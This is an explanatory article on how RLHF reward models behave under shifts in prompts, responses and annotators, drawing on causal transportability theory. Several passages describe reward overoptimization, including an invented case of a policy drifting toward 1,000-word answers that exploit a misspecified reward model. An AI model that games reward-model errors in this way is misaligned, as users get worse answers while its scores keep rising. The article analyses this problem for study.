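# Which kinds of distribution shift a learned reward function can be expected to survive

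## What is a learned reward function, and what would it mean for it to survive a shift?

A learned reward function, or reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would find that response. Developers of language models fit it to human choices because nobody can write code that defines what makes an answer helpful or tactful, but most people shown two answers can pick the better one. They then use the score to train the language model further. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimizing the language model against it.

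The comparisons come from one setting, the source, and the reward model is used in another, the target, where the prompts, the responses or the people may differ. Statisticians call such a difference a distribution shift. The old judgments remain valid under some shifts but become useless under others. Transportability theory, a branch of causal inference, gives conditions under which a finding from one population holds in another. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out the theory for cases such as using a medical trial in one city to inform decisions in another. Reward models pose the same kind of problem, with annotators' choices in place of patients' outcomes.

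### From comparisons to a score

Collection starts with a prompt, x, which may be a question, an instruction or a conversation so far. A language model, called the policy in this literature, produces two responses, y and y'. An annotator picks one, and the recorded choice is the label, l. The annotator's traits, a, are the characteristics that affect this choice, such as expertise, language and taste.

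OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes one such collection. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The data for the reward model covered some 33,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to infer what those customers wanted. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

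Companies still pay professional annotators, but they also get feedback from other sources. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that chat applications sometimes ask users which of two answers is better, or collect a thumbs up or down, and that many developers now have another language model do the judging. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually keep only which answer was preferred.

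The labels reflect a judgment probability, the chance that an annotator prefers y to y' for prompt x. It can be defined for annotators with given traits or averaged over a stated population. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses the averaged version, the chance that a randomly drawn member of the target population prefers y.

To get from probabilities to scores, developers almost always assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and supposes that an item beats a rival with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength. If each strength is e raised to the power of a reward r, then

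P(y preferred to y' | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y') ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The reward model itself is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number in place of a next word. For each comparison, as Lambert derives step by step, fitting by maximum likelihood means minimizing the loss

−log σ( score of the preferred response − score of the rejected response ).

Suppose 73 of 100 annotators prefer y to y'. If the model scores both responses equally, it predicts an even split, and the average loss is 0.69. A gap of 1 in favor of y implies a probability of σ(1) = 0.73 and lowers the average loss to 0.58. A gap of 3 implies 95% and raises the average loss to 0.86, because each of the 27 dissenting labels then contributes about 3.05. The loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, which is the logarithm of the 73-to-27 odds in favor of y.

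*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that comparisons determine differences in reward but not its absolute level. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

The Bradley–Terry model can also be wrong. If most annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores reproduces the votes. Halpern and colleagues prove that when the model is wrong, but has unlimited data and can give each response any score, the fit ranks responses by their average chance of beating a rival drawn at random from the candidate responses. The ranking can therefore depend on which rivals the source contained.

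### From a score to a policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy produces N responses to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, developers fine-tune the policy on the selected responses. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Selecting the best response to each prompt yields one per prompt, while selecting the five highest scores overall yields two for the third prompt and none for the fifth. The second method compares scores across prompts, but comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine how scores for different prompts relate.

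Reinforcement learning changes the policy directly. The usual objective is

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy),

where the reference is the policy as it stood before this stage of training. The KL divergence is an average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the density ratio: how much more probable the new policy makes a response than the old one did. It measures in nats how far the policy has moved, and β sets the price of moving. With an ideal optimizer, each response ends up with its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. At β = 0.5, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 7. At β = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 22,000. Halpern and colleagues draw the consequence that errors which look minor when the reward model is fitted can grow large once a policy optimizes against it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama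 (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual symptom, overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality that people see stalls or falls.

### Three ways the setting can change

According to Halpern and colleagues, a reward model has to generalize to unseen prompts, unseen responses and a broader population than the annotators who supplied the labels.

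The prompts change when, say, a company fits a reward model to everyday chat and then uses it to score answers about tax law. In a clean test of this shift, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, fitted reward models to comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles judged by the same annotators. New prompts also bring new responses, since a summary of a news story differs from a summary of a Reddit post, but in a pure prompt shift the policy still turns prompts into responses in the same way.

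A response shift occurs when the prompts stay the same but the writer of the responses changes. For example, an upgraded chatbot might answer the same questions at twice the length, with headings. Lin and colleagues created such a shift by keeping the prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and having versions of Llama 3 write new responses. Training a policy on a reward model also produces a response shift, because the training is meant to change what the policy writes.

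When a hospital adopts an assistant whose reward model learned from contractors' judgments, nurses replace contractors as the judges of its answers. Casper and colleagues report that roughly half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old. Even small changes to the pool of annotators can matter. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent, and the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, although the texts were unchanged.

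The same people can also judge differently when their instructions change. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats the choice of annotators and the wording of their instructions as separate design decisions, which existing pipelines make very differently. It is useful here too to separate a change in the annotator mix from a change in how labels are made.

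In practice, several kinds of shift tend to happen together. Lin and colleagues also trained on one public dataset and tested on five others, which they class as a mixture of prompt and response shifts. In some of those tests the judges changed too, since GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback and people labeled Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like the jargon. When a chatbot starts serving such experts, its prompts, responses and judges all change at once.

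### Three meanings of "survive"

Whether a reward function survives one of these shifts could be a question about the data, the fitted model or the policy trained on that model.

1. The target's judgment probabilities are identifiable from the source data. Pearl and Bareinboim define a quantity as identifiable, under stated assumptions, if any two causal models that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same data also agree on the quantity. For a reward model, that means unlimited comparisons from the source, perhaps together with some facts about the target such as its mix of annotators, would pin down how the target's annotators choose.
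2. The fitted model predicts those choices accurately. A real reward model has finite data and a limited family of functions, and it can miss an answer that the data contain in principle.
3. A policy trained on the model, or a procedure that picks samples by its score, does well by the target's judgments.

An invented case shows how much these can differ. Readers judge answers only by length and like 400 words best. Their true reward for an answer of w hundred words is −(w − 4)²/4. The source policy writes answers of 100, 200 and 300 words equally often, and each of the other lengths up to 1,000 words about once in a million answers. The reward model can represent only scores that are linear in length. Then the responses change, while the readers and their tastes stay the same.

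Judgments are identifiable here because every length occasionally appears in the source. With unlimited data, we could learn how readers choose between any two lengths. But the common cases determine the slope of the straight line, which is about one point per hundred words.

| Comparison | Readers who prefer the longer answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words against 100 | 78% | 73% |
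| 300 words against 200 | 68% | 73% |
| 300 words against 100 | 88% | 88% |
| 800 words against 400 | 2% | 98% |

The model appears reasonably accurate on the source's usual answers, but it ranks long answers in almost exactly the reverse of readers' order, so its accuracy has not survived the shift. A policy trained on this score under a weak KL penalty will move toward 1,000-word answers, and readers would prefer an old 200-word answer to one of these more than 99.9% of the time.

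The reward model in this example fails because it is misspecified, meaning that no function it can represent matches the readers' true judgments. Ackermann and colleagues argue that this is normal in RLHF. The parameters that best fit the original policy's responses are generally not the ones that best fit a later policy's responses, and more data from the original policy does not fix this. The one-in-a-million tail is also realistic, since a language model gives every possible response some probability, however tiny.

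An inaccurate reward model can still lead to a good policy. With the flawed model, best-of-4 sampling from the old policy would nearly always pick the longest of the common answers, which is also the one readers like best. A reward model that doubled every true score gap would predict the wrong vote shares but still pick the right winner each time. Conversely, a model with good average accuracy can lead to a bad policy if its few bad errors fall on the responses the policy learns to produce.

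### Why the cause of a shift matters

Machine-learning researchers usually classify shifts by which part of the data's distribution has changed. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. Under concept shift, that relationship changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates covariate shift with a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones, and concept shift with a revised treatment protocol that changes how patients' features relate to their outcomes.

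For a reward model, the inputs are the prompt and the two responses, and the label is the annotator's choice. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption where inputs cause labels. That condition holds here because the annotator reads the texts and then chooses, so new prompts and new responses look like covariate shift. Ackermann and colleagues interpret overoptimization as covariate shift combined with misspecification.

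A change of annotators is harder to classify, because the type of shift depends on what the analyst recorded. Suppose 80% of experts prefer the more technical of two answers, compared with 30% of lay readers. If experts make up a fifth of the source's annotators and three fifths of the target's, the technical answer's share of the vote rises from 40% to 60%. The majority now prefers the other answer, even though neither group's preferences have changed. An analyst who recorded expertise would treat it as another input and report a covariate shift, while one who recorded only texts and labels would report a concept shift.

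Now suppose that the mix of annotators stayed the same but the project manager told them to reward technical precision. The vote could again move from 40% to 60%, and a table of prompts, responses and labels would look identical in the two cases. If the mix of annotators changed, anyone who knows the share of experts in the target can reweight the old labels. If the instructions changed, reweighting by expertise will not help, because the old labels reflect a different criterion. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional case with the same structure, in which a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the input data differ and reweight the training cases, with little effect. The real cause is different monitoring equipment, which calls for recalibration.

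Concept shift is also a difficult category because it presupposes cases that occur in both settings. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition breaks down where source and target inputs do not overlap. For example, if the source had no prompts in Portuguese, there is no old rule for those prompts to compare with a new one.

Pearl and Bareinboim give the general argument with a trial in Los Angeles whose result must be applied to New York, where some measured trait has a different distribution. If the trait is age, and age changes how people respond to the treatment, the analyst should reweight the age-specific results to match New York's population. If the trait is language skill, which is only a proxy for age, and the cities have the same age distribution but New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier, the Los Angeles result carries over without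 adjustment. The first case can produce any set of frequencies that the second can, so the analyst has to know or assume which mechanism differs between the cities to decide whether to reweight.

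## How does a selection diagram decide what carries over to a new setting?

A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes that mark which mechanisms may differ between two settings. Fixed rules applied to the diagram show whether a finding from the source setting holds unchanged in the target, needs reweighting, or is of no use there. Pearl and Bareinboim developed the method for experiments on people, so its standard vocabulary is medical. Here t is the treatment, o is the outcome and z is a measured trait such as age, since x and y already stand for prompts and responses.

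### Causes, interventions and paths

A structural causal model describes how each variable in a system gets its value. It contains observed variables, background variables for everything outside the model, a function that sets each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. For a treatment that people choose for themselves, and that works differently at different ages, the functions could be

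z = f_Z(u_Z),  t = f_T(z, u_T),  o = f_O(t, z, u_O),

where each u collects the background factors behind one variable. The causal graph has an arrow into each variable from every other observed variable in its function, here z → t, z → o and t → o. An analyst can draw it without knowing the functions themselves. The missing arrows are the strong assumptions. Leaving language skill out of f_O, for instance, amounts to assuming that better language skills would not by themselves change anyone's recovery. When two variables share an unobserved cause, a dashed two-headed arc joins them.

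An intervention, written do(t), replaces the function for t with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. A randomized trial estimates P(o | do(t)), the chance of outcome o if everyone received treatment t. P(o | t) is the chance of o among the people who happened to receive t.

As an invented example, suppose 70% of people in Los Angeles are under 50. With the treatment, 80% of these younger people recover and 50% of older people do. Without it, the figures are 60% and 40%. In a trial, 71% would recover with the treatment and 54% without it. But suppose people choose for themselves, and only 10% of younger people take the treatment while 70% of older people do. Three quarters of the treated are then older, compared with one eighth of the untreated, and the recovery rate is 57.5% in both the treated and untreated groups. The treatment raises recovery by 17 points, but comparing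 people who chose it with people who didn't shows no difference. Age is a confounder here because it affects both whether people take the treatment and whether they recover.

To find out whether one variable can carry information about another, we trace every path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether each is open or blocked. In the chain treatment → blood pressure → stroke, the treatment predicts strokes, but not among people with the same blood pressure. Holding the middle variable fixed therefore blocks the path.

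A fork such as language skill ← age → recovery behaves the same way. If older people have better language skills and recover less often, language skill predicts recovery across the whole city but not among people of the same age.

Conditioning on a collider, a variable that two arrows on a path point into, opens the path instead of blocking it. Suppose the diagram contains age → treatment ← distance from the clinic, and age and distance are unrelated across the city. If few younger people will travel far for the treatment, then a treated person who lives far away is probably older. Looking only at treated people has opened the path between age and distance, which was blocked before. Pearl and Bareinboim compare this to tossing two coins. Once you know that at least one landed tails, if one is heads, the other must be tails.

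A set of variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of some chain or fork on the path. It also blocks the path if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor anything the collider affects. A set that blocks every path between two variables d-separates them, which means they are independent given the set, whatever the functions are.

### Marking what differs

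Suppose the source and the target have structural causal models with the same variables and the same graph. Their selection diagram is that graph plus an arrow S → v for every variable v whose function or background factors might differ between them. Moving from the source to the target then means changing the value of S. If P* is the distribution in the target, then P*(o | do(t)) equals P(o | do(t), S = target). To tell whether a finding carries over, we therefore check whether the outcome depends on S.

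Leaving a selection node off a variable is a substantive assumption that the variable's mechanism is the same in both settings. An analyst who put a node on every variable would make no such assumption and so could not carry anything over from one setting to the other.

For preference comparisons, the main variables are the prompt, the responses, the annotator's traits and the label. S_X marks a possible change in which prompts arrive, S_Y in how responses depend on prompts, and S_A in the mix of annotators. S_L marks a possible change in how an annotator with given traits labels a given prompt and set of responses.

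Pearl and Bareinboim call a target quantity transportable if it is identifiable from the diagram and the data. The data can include observations and experiments from the source, but only observations from the target. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) applies the same definition to several sources. In one of its examples, one source supplies observations and another supplies an experiment, and neither fully matches the target. The second source differs from the target in how one variable is determined, but its experimenters set that variable themselves, so the difference does not affect the experiment's results.

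### From Los Angeles to New York

Return to the treatment trial in Los Angeles, and suppose New Yorkers are older but otherwise alike, so that S points only at z. The chance of recovery in New York if everyone took the treatment is an average over age groups:

P*(o | do(t)) = Σ_z P*(o | do(t), z) × P*(z | do(t)).

The treatment doesn't change anyone's age, so the weight P*(z | do(t)) is just P*(z), the share of New Yorkers in each age group. The intervention also removes the arrow from age to treatment, which leaves S → z → o as the only path from S to the outcome. Holding age fixed blocks it. Recovery rates within an age group are therefore the same in both cities, and we can use the ones from Los Angeles:

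P*(o | do(t)) = Σ_z P(o | do(t), z) × P*(z).

If 60% of New Yorkers are 50 or over, the recovery rate in New York is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62% with treatment and 48% without it. The treatment therefore adds 14 percentage points in New York, compared with 17 in Los Angeles.

Demographers have long used this calculation, which they call standardization. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, stress that it is valid only under certain conditions, which are easy to break. Suppose neither city recorded age, but both recorded language skill, which improves with age and has no effect on recovery. Among every 100 people in Los Angeles, all 30 older people and 10 of the 70 younger ones have high skill. With the treatment, 57.5% of the high-skill group and 80% of the low-skill group would recover. In New York, 80 people in 100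 have high skill, so reweighting by skill gives a recovery rate of 0.8 × 57.5% + 0.2 × 80% = 62%. Whether that is right depends on why New Yorkers have better language skills.

| Why more New Yorkers have high skill | No adjustment | Reweighting by skill | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ages as Los Angeles, but they learn earlier | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| Same learning at each age, but 77% are older | 71% | 62% | 57% |

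If New Yorkers learn earlier, the reweighting corrects for an age difference that doesn't exist. If they are older instead, it corrects too little, because a high-skill New Yorker is more likely to be old than a high-skill Angeleno.

The graph explains the error in the first row. If the cities differ only in how people acquire skill, the path from S to the outcome is S → skill ← age → recovery. Skill is a collider, which blocks the path, so the overall result carries over without adjustment. Splitting the population by skill opens the path, which is how adjusting for more variables can make a valid result invalid. High-skill New Yorkers include many more young people than high-skill Angelenos do, and 69% of the New Yorkers would recover with the treatment, compared with 57.5% of the Angelenos.

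*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) studies the general form of this problem, in which an unmeasured trait changes how people respond and is distributed differently in the two populations, even among people who match on everything measured. The trial's result carries over if the trait doesn't affect the response or if its distribution doesn't shift, but in general we can't tell from the data whether either is true. Randomizing the trial doesn't help, because it removes confounding within Los Angeles but leaves the difference between the cities.

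### Tests for carrying a result over

Pearl and Bareinboim call a quantity directly transportable if it has the same value in both settings. To test for this on the diagram, we delete every arrow into t, which mimics an experiment on t, and check whether t and any other variables the quantity conditions on together block all paths from S to o. If the cities differ in age, the recovery rates within each age group pass the test, but the overall rate fails. The overall rate does pass if the cities differ instead in how people acquire skill, though the rates within each skill group then fail.

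The same test applies if S points only at the treatment, perhaps because insurers pay for it in New York but not in Los Angeles, so different people end up taking it. Deleting the arrows into t disconnects S from every other variable, so P(o | do(t)) is the same in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim state in their Corollary 2 that an analyst can ignore a selection node that points directly into the treatment. They explain that randomization in the experiment removes differences in people's propensity to get treated. The corollary also covers any other selection node that the test separates from the outcome, such as the one on language skill.

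If the overall effect fails the test, the analyst may still be able to carry it over by adjusting for some set of measured variables. A set is S-admissible if, after the arrows into t are deleted, holding the set and t fixed separates S from o. If the set is S-admissible and consists of traits people had before treatment, the analyst can take the source's results for each combination of traits and reweight them to the target's mix. Age is S-admissible when the cities differ only in age. If they differ only in how people acquire skill, the empty set is S-admissible and no reweighting is needed. When the treatment changes the measured variable, as a drug changes blood pressure, the weights must come from that variable's distribution under treatment.

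If S points at the outcome, because New Yorkers respond differently even at the same age, the Los Angeles trial can't tell us the treatment's effect in New York, since no set of variables can block a direct arrow. Observations from New York can, if nothing there affects both treatment and outcome, because P*(o | do(t)) then equals P*(o | t). Pearl and Bareinboim call this trivial transportability, because it uses only the target's own data.

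Bareinboim and Pearl's 2013 paper also shows that when an experiment fixes all of the outcome's direct causes at once, the outcome's response to those causes is transportable if no selection node points at the outcome. The effect of a single cause may not be transportable under the same condition. Suppose the treatment works through an intermediate variable, and an unobserved factor affects both the treatment and that variable. A selection node on the intermediate variable can then make the treatment's effect impossible to transport, even though the outcome's own mechanism is the same in both settings.

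### When no formula exists

In the smallest selection diagram for which no method can determine a treatment's effect in the new setting, the outcome's mechanism differs between the two settings, and an unobserved variable affects both treatment and outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl prove this by constructing two models that match on all the available data but give different effects in the new setting.

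In both Los Angeles and New York, half the people have a hidden trait that makes them choose a treatment, and the other half decline it. In Los Angeles, people recover only if they get the opposite of what they would have chosen, so nobody recovers when people choose freely, and half recover in a trial that assigns the treatment at random. In New York, where nobody has run a trial, everyone who chooses freely recovers. New Yorkers may recover only if they get what they would have chosen, or they may always recover.

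| | Los Angeles, free choice | Los Angeles, trial | New York, free choice | New York, everyone treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Yorkers recover if they get what they would choose | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| New Yorkers always recover | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The data fill the first three columns and are the same under both explanations, so the fourth column can't be calculated from them. Data from more patients of the same kinds wouldn't help. Filling in the fourth column would require a trial in New York or a further assumption.

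For larger diagrams, analysts can use the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions such as P(o | do(t), S). Depending on which variables are d-separated, they can add or remove an observation or an intervention, or exchange one for the other. They look for an expression in which S appears only in terms without a do. Terms without S come from the source's experiments, and terms without a do come from observing the target. The formula for age has this form, since P(o | do(t), z) doesn't involve S and P*(z) doesn't involve an intervention.

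An analyst who fails to find such an expression might have missed it. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) reports a proof by Bareinboim and Pearl, from the same year, that a causal effect is transportable only if the rules can reach such an expression. The 2013 paper turns the search into an algorithm. The algorithm splits the target quantity into factors and tries to obtain each one from the source's experiments or the target's observations. If it can't obtain a factor from either, it stops and returns the part of the graph responsible, which always contains a pattern called an s-hedge. The hidden-trait story is the smallest case of this pattern.

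Bareinboim and Pearl prove that the algorithm is complete. If it fails, there are always two models that fit the diagram and the data but give different answers for the target, so no formula exists without further assumptions, such as that effects are linear or that age and treatment don't interact. Pearl and Bareinboim call their results a worst-case analysis because they let every variable change the effect of every other, and they note that stronger assumptions can allow more results to carry over.

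When an exact value can't be carried over to a new setting, it may still be possible to find a range for it. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim derive bounds on quantities such as a classifier's error in an unseen setting. For linear models, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, calculate intervals that are sure to contain the true answer if the shift is no larger than a size the analyst declares. That size is hard to choose. In a test on ecological data from Portland, they picked the size that best matched the target's observational data, but it was too small, and the narrower of their two kinds of interval missed the true answer for all four interventions.

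### From effects to predictions

A reward model predicts choices, and prediction uses P(o | t), the distribution of the outcome among cases that happen to have t, whereas an experiment measures P(o | do(t)). In *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions*, Correa and Bareinboim (2019) solve the prediction version of the problem, which they call statistical transportability. The analyst wants to find P*(o | t) in the target using observations of all the variables in the source but only some of them in the target.

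Their opening example is an online shop that shows different advertising formats, t, to customers of different ages, z, and records who buys, o. The shop is about to enter a new country. If only the age distribution differs there, census data are enough:

P*(o | t) = Σ_z P(o | t, z) P(t | z) P*(z) / Σ_z P(t | z) P*(z).

The formula averages the purchase rates for each age, weighted by the ages of the people who will see format t in the new country. If the shop also changes how it chooses formats, it must replace P(t | z) with the new rule. If customers of the same age buy differently in the new country, the shop has to measure P*(o | t) there with new data.

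A selection node on the treatment therefore matters for a prediction, even though Corollary 2 lets an analyst ignore it when estimating a causal effect. Among Angelenos who chose the treatment, 57.5% recovered. If New Yorkers had the same age distribution but took the treatment equally often at every age, 71% of those treated would recover, although the treatment works identically in both cities. If New Yorkers of each age chose the treatment as often as Angelenos do, but 60% of New Yorkers were in the older group, 53% of those treated would recover.

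Both differences disappear once the prediction also uses age, because P*(o | t, z) equals P(o | t, z) in each case. A predictor that leaves out a relevant cause depends on how common that cause is. Correa and Bareinboim point out that an analyst may have to measure a variable in the target even though the prediction doesn't include it. Annotators' expertise is such a variable for a reward model that takes only text as input.

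Correa and Bareinboim's algorithm, like the one for experiments, is complete, meaning that it returns a formula whenever one exists. They also use it to find the effects of interventions that set a variable at random or by a rule, rather than to a constant.

### What the diagrams take for granted

All these results assume a known graph and a known list of mechanisms that may differ. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that this takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for one population. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability Without Graphs*, observe that analysts rarely have the graph. Their method searches for S-admissible sets without one, but it needs both observational data from the target and an experiment from another setting.

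The 2014 theory also covers only differences between the populations themselves, not differences caused by sample selection. If a company discards annotators because their answers look inconsistent, it creates a selection difference, which requires separate methods.

The source and target must also share the same variables. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) loosens this requirement for the related task of merging datasets or causal models by letting their variables describe the same things at different levels of detail, but it doesn't provide a test of transportability.

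Another requirement is overlap, also called positivity. For studies of people, *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) defines it as the condition that, within every group the analyst adjusts for, each person in the target has some chance of being represented in the source. If the trial in Los Angeles enrolled nobody over 80, it can't provide the recovery rate for that age group that the formula for New York requires. Correa and Bareinboim assume that every combination of values has a positive probability, however small.

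A tiny probability is enough for the theorems because they assume unlimited data. With limited data, estimates can be poor even when overlap holds. If only 10 of the treated patients in the trial were older, chance alone would give their recovery rate a typical error of 16 percentage points. Older people make up 60% of New York, so the city's estimate would typically be off by more than 9 points.

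Finally, the theorems place no limit on the form of the functions. The formula for age is valid however age and treatment interact, but using it requires estimating the recovery rate of each age group separately. Someone who fits a straight line to mostly young patients and extends it to older ones can badly misestimate the recovery rate in New York, even with unlimited data. The linear reward model for readers who liked 400-word answers failed in this way, although its data contained the right answer.

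## When do comparison data identify preferences at all?

Comparison data record how particular people judged particular texts, but a reward model has to predict how a whole population would judge texts that most of its members never saw. The recorded judgments can differ from the population's even if nothing shifts between source and target. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar borrow from the statistics of medical trials to work out when the recorded judgments determine the population's.

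### Comparisons as treatments

One approach models a prompt and its two responses as a treatment and the label as its outcome. Each annotator has a potential label, L(x; y, y'), for every possible triple of a prompt x and responses y and y'. It equals 1 if the annotator would choose y and 0 if they would choose y'. An annotator who labels a few hundred triples reveals only those potential labels and leaves the rest unknown, much as a patient who takes a drug never finds out how they would have fared without it.

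The average potential label, E[L(x; y, y')], is the share of the population that would choose y if everyone judged the triple (x, y, y'). This is the judgment probability, written P(l = 1 | do(x, y, y')) in do-notation. The data give the share among only the people who saw the triple, E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y' = y']. The two shares are equal if three conditions hold.

The first is consistency, which means that the label on record is the annotator's potential label for the triple on record. It fails if the record leaves out something that affects the choice, such as which response was on the left. Suppose 70% of people choose y when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right, and the dataset stores only the winner and the loser. The vote for y can be anywhere between 50% and 70%, depending on how often the software put y on the left. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping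 or Herding?*, used a language model as a judge and avoided this problem by running every comparison in both orders and taking a majority vote. Other responses on the screen could also affect the choice. OpenAI's contractors ranked up to nine responses at a time, and their choice between two may have depended on the others.

Unconfoundedness means that potential labels are independent of which triple a person gets, so the people who see a triple would judge it like everyone else. This often fails when users write their own prompts. In the earlier example, 80% of experts and 30% of lay readers prefer the more technical answer. If experts make up a fifth of users, 40% of all users would prefer it. But if an expert is 16 times as likely as a lay reader to ask the question, experts cast 80% of the votes and the technical answer wins 70% of them. More data of the same kind would measure the 70%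 more precisely without bringing it closer to 40%.

The company could assign prompts to annotators at random, which would bring the vote back to 40%. Or it could record expertise and estimate the judgment probability separately for each group, since unconfoundedness then only has to hold within each group. Missing labels can cause the same bias. If experts skip comparisons in which both answers contain errors, lay readers decide those comparisons, even when the company assigns prompts at random.

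Positivity requires every triple to have some chance of appearing in the data. If an analyst splits the annotators by traits, this must hold within each group, which is much harder to satisfy. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use for an experiment on users' aims, annotators judged one set of responses by helpfulness and another set, with very different prompts, by harmlessness. We therefore can't tell from the original labels which of two answers to a prompt from the harmlessness set is more helpful.

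### From votes to reward differences

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's Proposition 1 states that, under these three conditions, the observed share equals the judgment probability. The proof takes two steps:

Comparison data identify the average preference between responses y and y' to a prompt x when E[L(x; y, y')] = E[L(x; y, y') | X = x, Y = y, Y' = y'] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y' = y']. Here L(x; y, y') is the label an annotator would give if shown that prompt and pair of responses, and L is the label recorded in the data. The first equality holds if the prompt and responses an annotator sees are independent of how that annotator would label them. The second holds if the recorded label is the one the annotator would give to the comparison shown.

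The left side averages over the whole population, and the middle averages the same potential labels over the people who saw the triple. Positivity ensures that there are such people, and unconfoundedness makes the two averages equal. The first step fails in the medical example, where the left side is 40% and the middle is 70%. Consistency allows the second step, which replaces potential labels with recorded ones.

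Nothing so far depends on the Bradley–Terry model. If that model also holds, a judgment probability p fixes the difference in reward:

r(x, y) − r(x, y') = log( p / (1 − p) ).

The true preference rate of 40% for the technical answer gives a reward difference of −0.41, while the confounded rate of 70% gives +0.85. A developer relying on the confounded data would therefore reward the technical answer, even though most users prefer the other one.

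If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold, a fitted reward model will get some judgment probabilities wrong even when the data determine all of them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley–Terry model can represent the judgments if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses in the data are independent of each other. They warn that the model may be misspecified if, for example, developers create the preferred response by editing the rejected one. In their simulations with about 131,000 comparisons, the fitted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was true and 6.6 points when it wasn't.

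### What no comparison within a prompt can determine

Even perfect data don't determine the absolute level of the rewards, because for any function c of the prompt x, r(x, y) + c(x) fits the judgments as well as r(x, y) does.

Adding a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt doesn't change how a reward function ranks answers to a single prompt, as in best-of-N sampling. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that it doesn't change the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty either. The term multiplies the probabilities of all responses to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when they are rescaled to sum to 1. But in practice, a badly chosen c(x) can make training unstable by adding noise to the estimated gradients, so developers often subtract a baseline from the reward.

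Scores for different prompts, however, may not be comparable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists routing and safety gating as uses that require further calibration of raw scores. Suppose a company sends a question to a human whenever the chatbot's best answer scores below 2. A tax answer that scores 1.5 and a recipe that scores 3 might be equally good, with the whole difference in score coming from c(x).

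The free constant also causes problems when developers combine several reward models, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out. Suppose model A scores two answers 1 and 0, while model B scores them −10 and −9. A cautious developer who takes the lower of the two scores for each answer gets −10 and −9, so the second answer wins. Adding 20 to both of B's scores changes none of its predictions, but the lower scores are now 1 and 0, so the first answer wins. Averaging the models' scores avoids this problem because the constants then add the same amount to every answer's score.

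Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a small penalty to the loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison. This pushes the average score for each prompt toward zero. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same penalty for a reward model that grades mathematical reasoning. But centering the scores on zero is only a convention. If the source policy wrote good recipes and bad tax advice, the scores for both would still average around zero, and a bad tax answer could outscore a decent recipe.

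To compare answers across prompts, developers need more than same-prompt comparisons. They can ask people to grade answers individually, or to compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt.

### From texts to features

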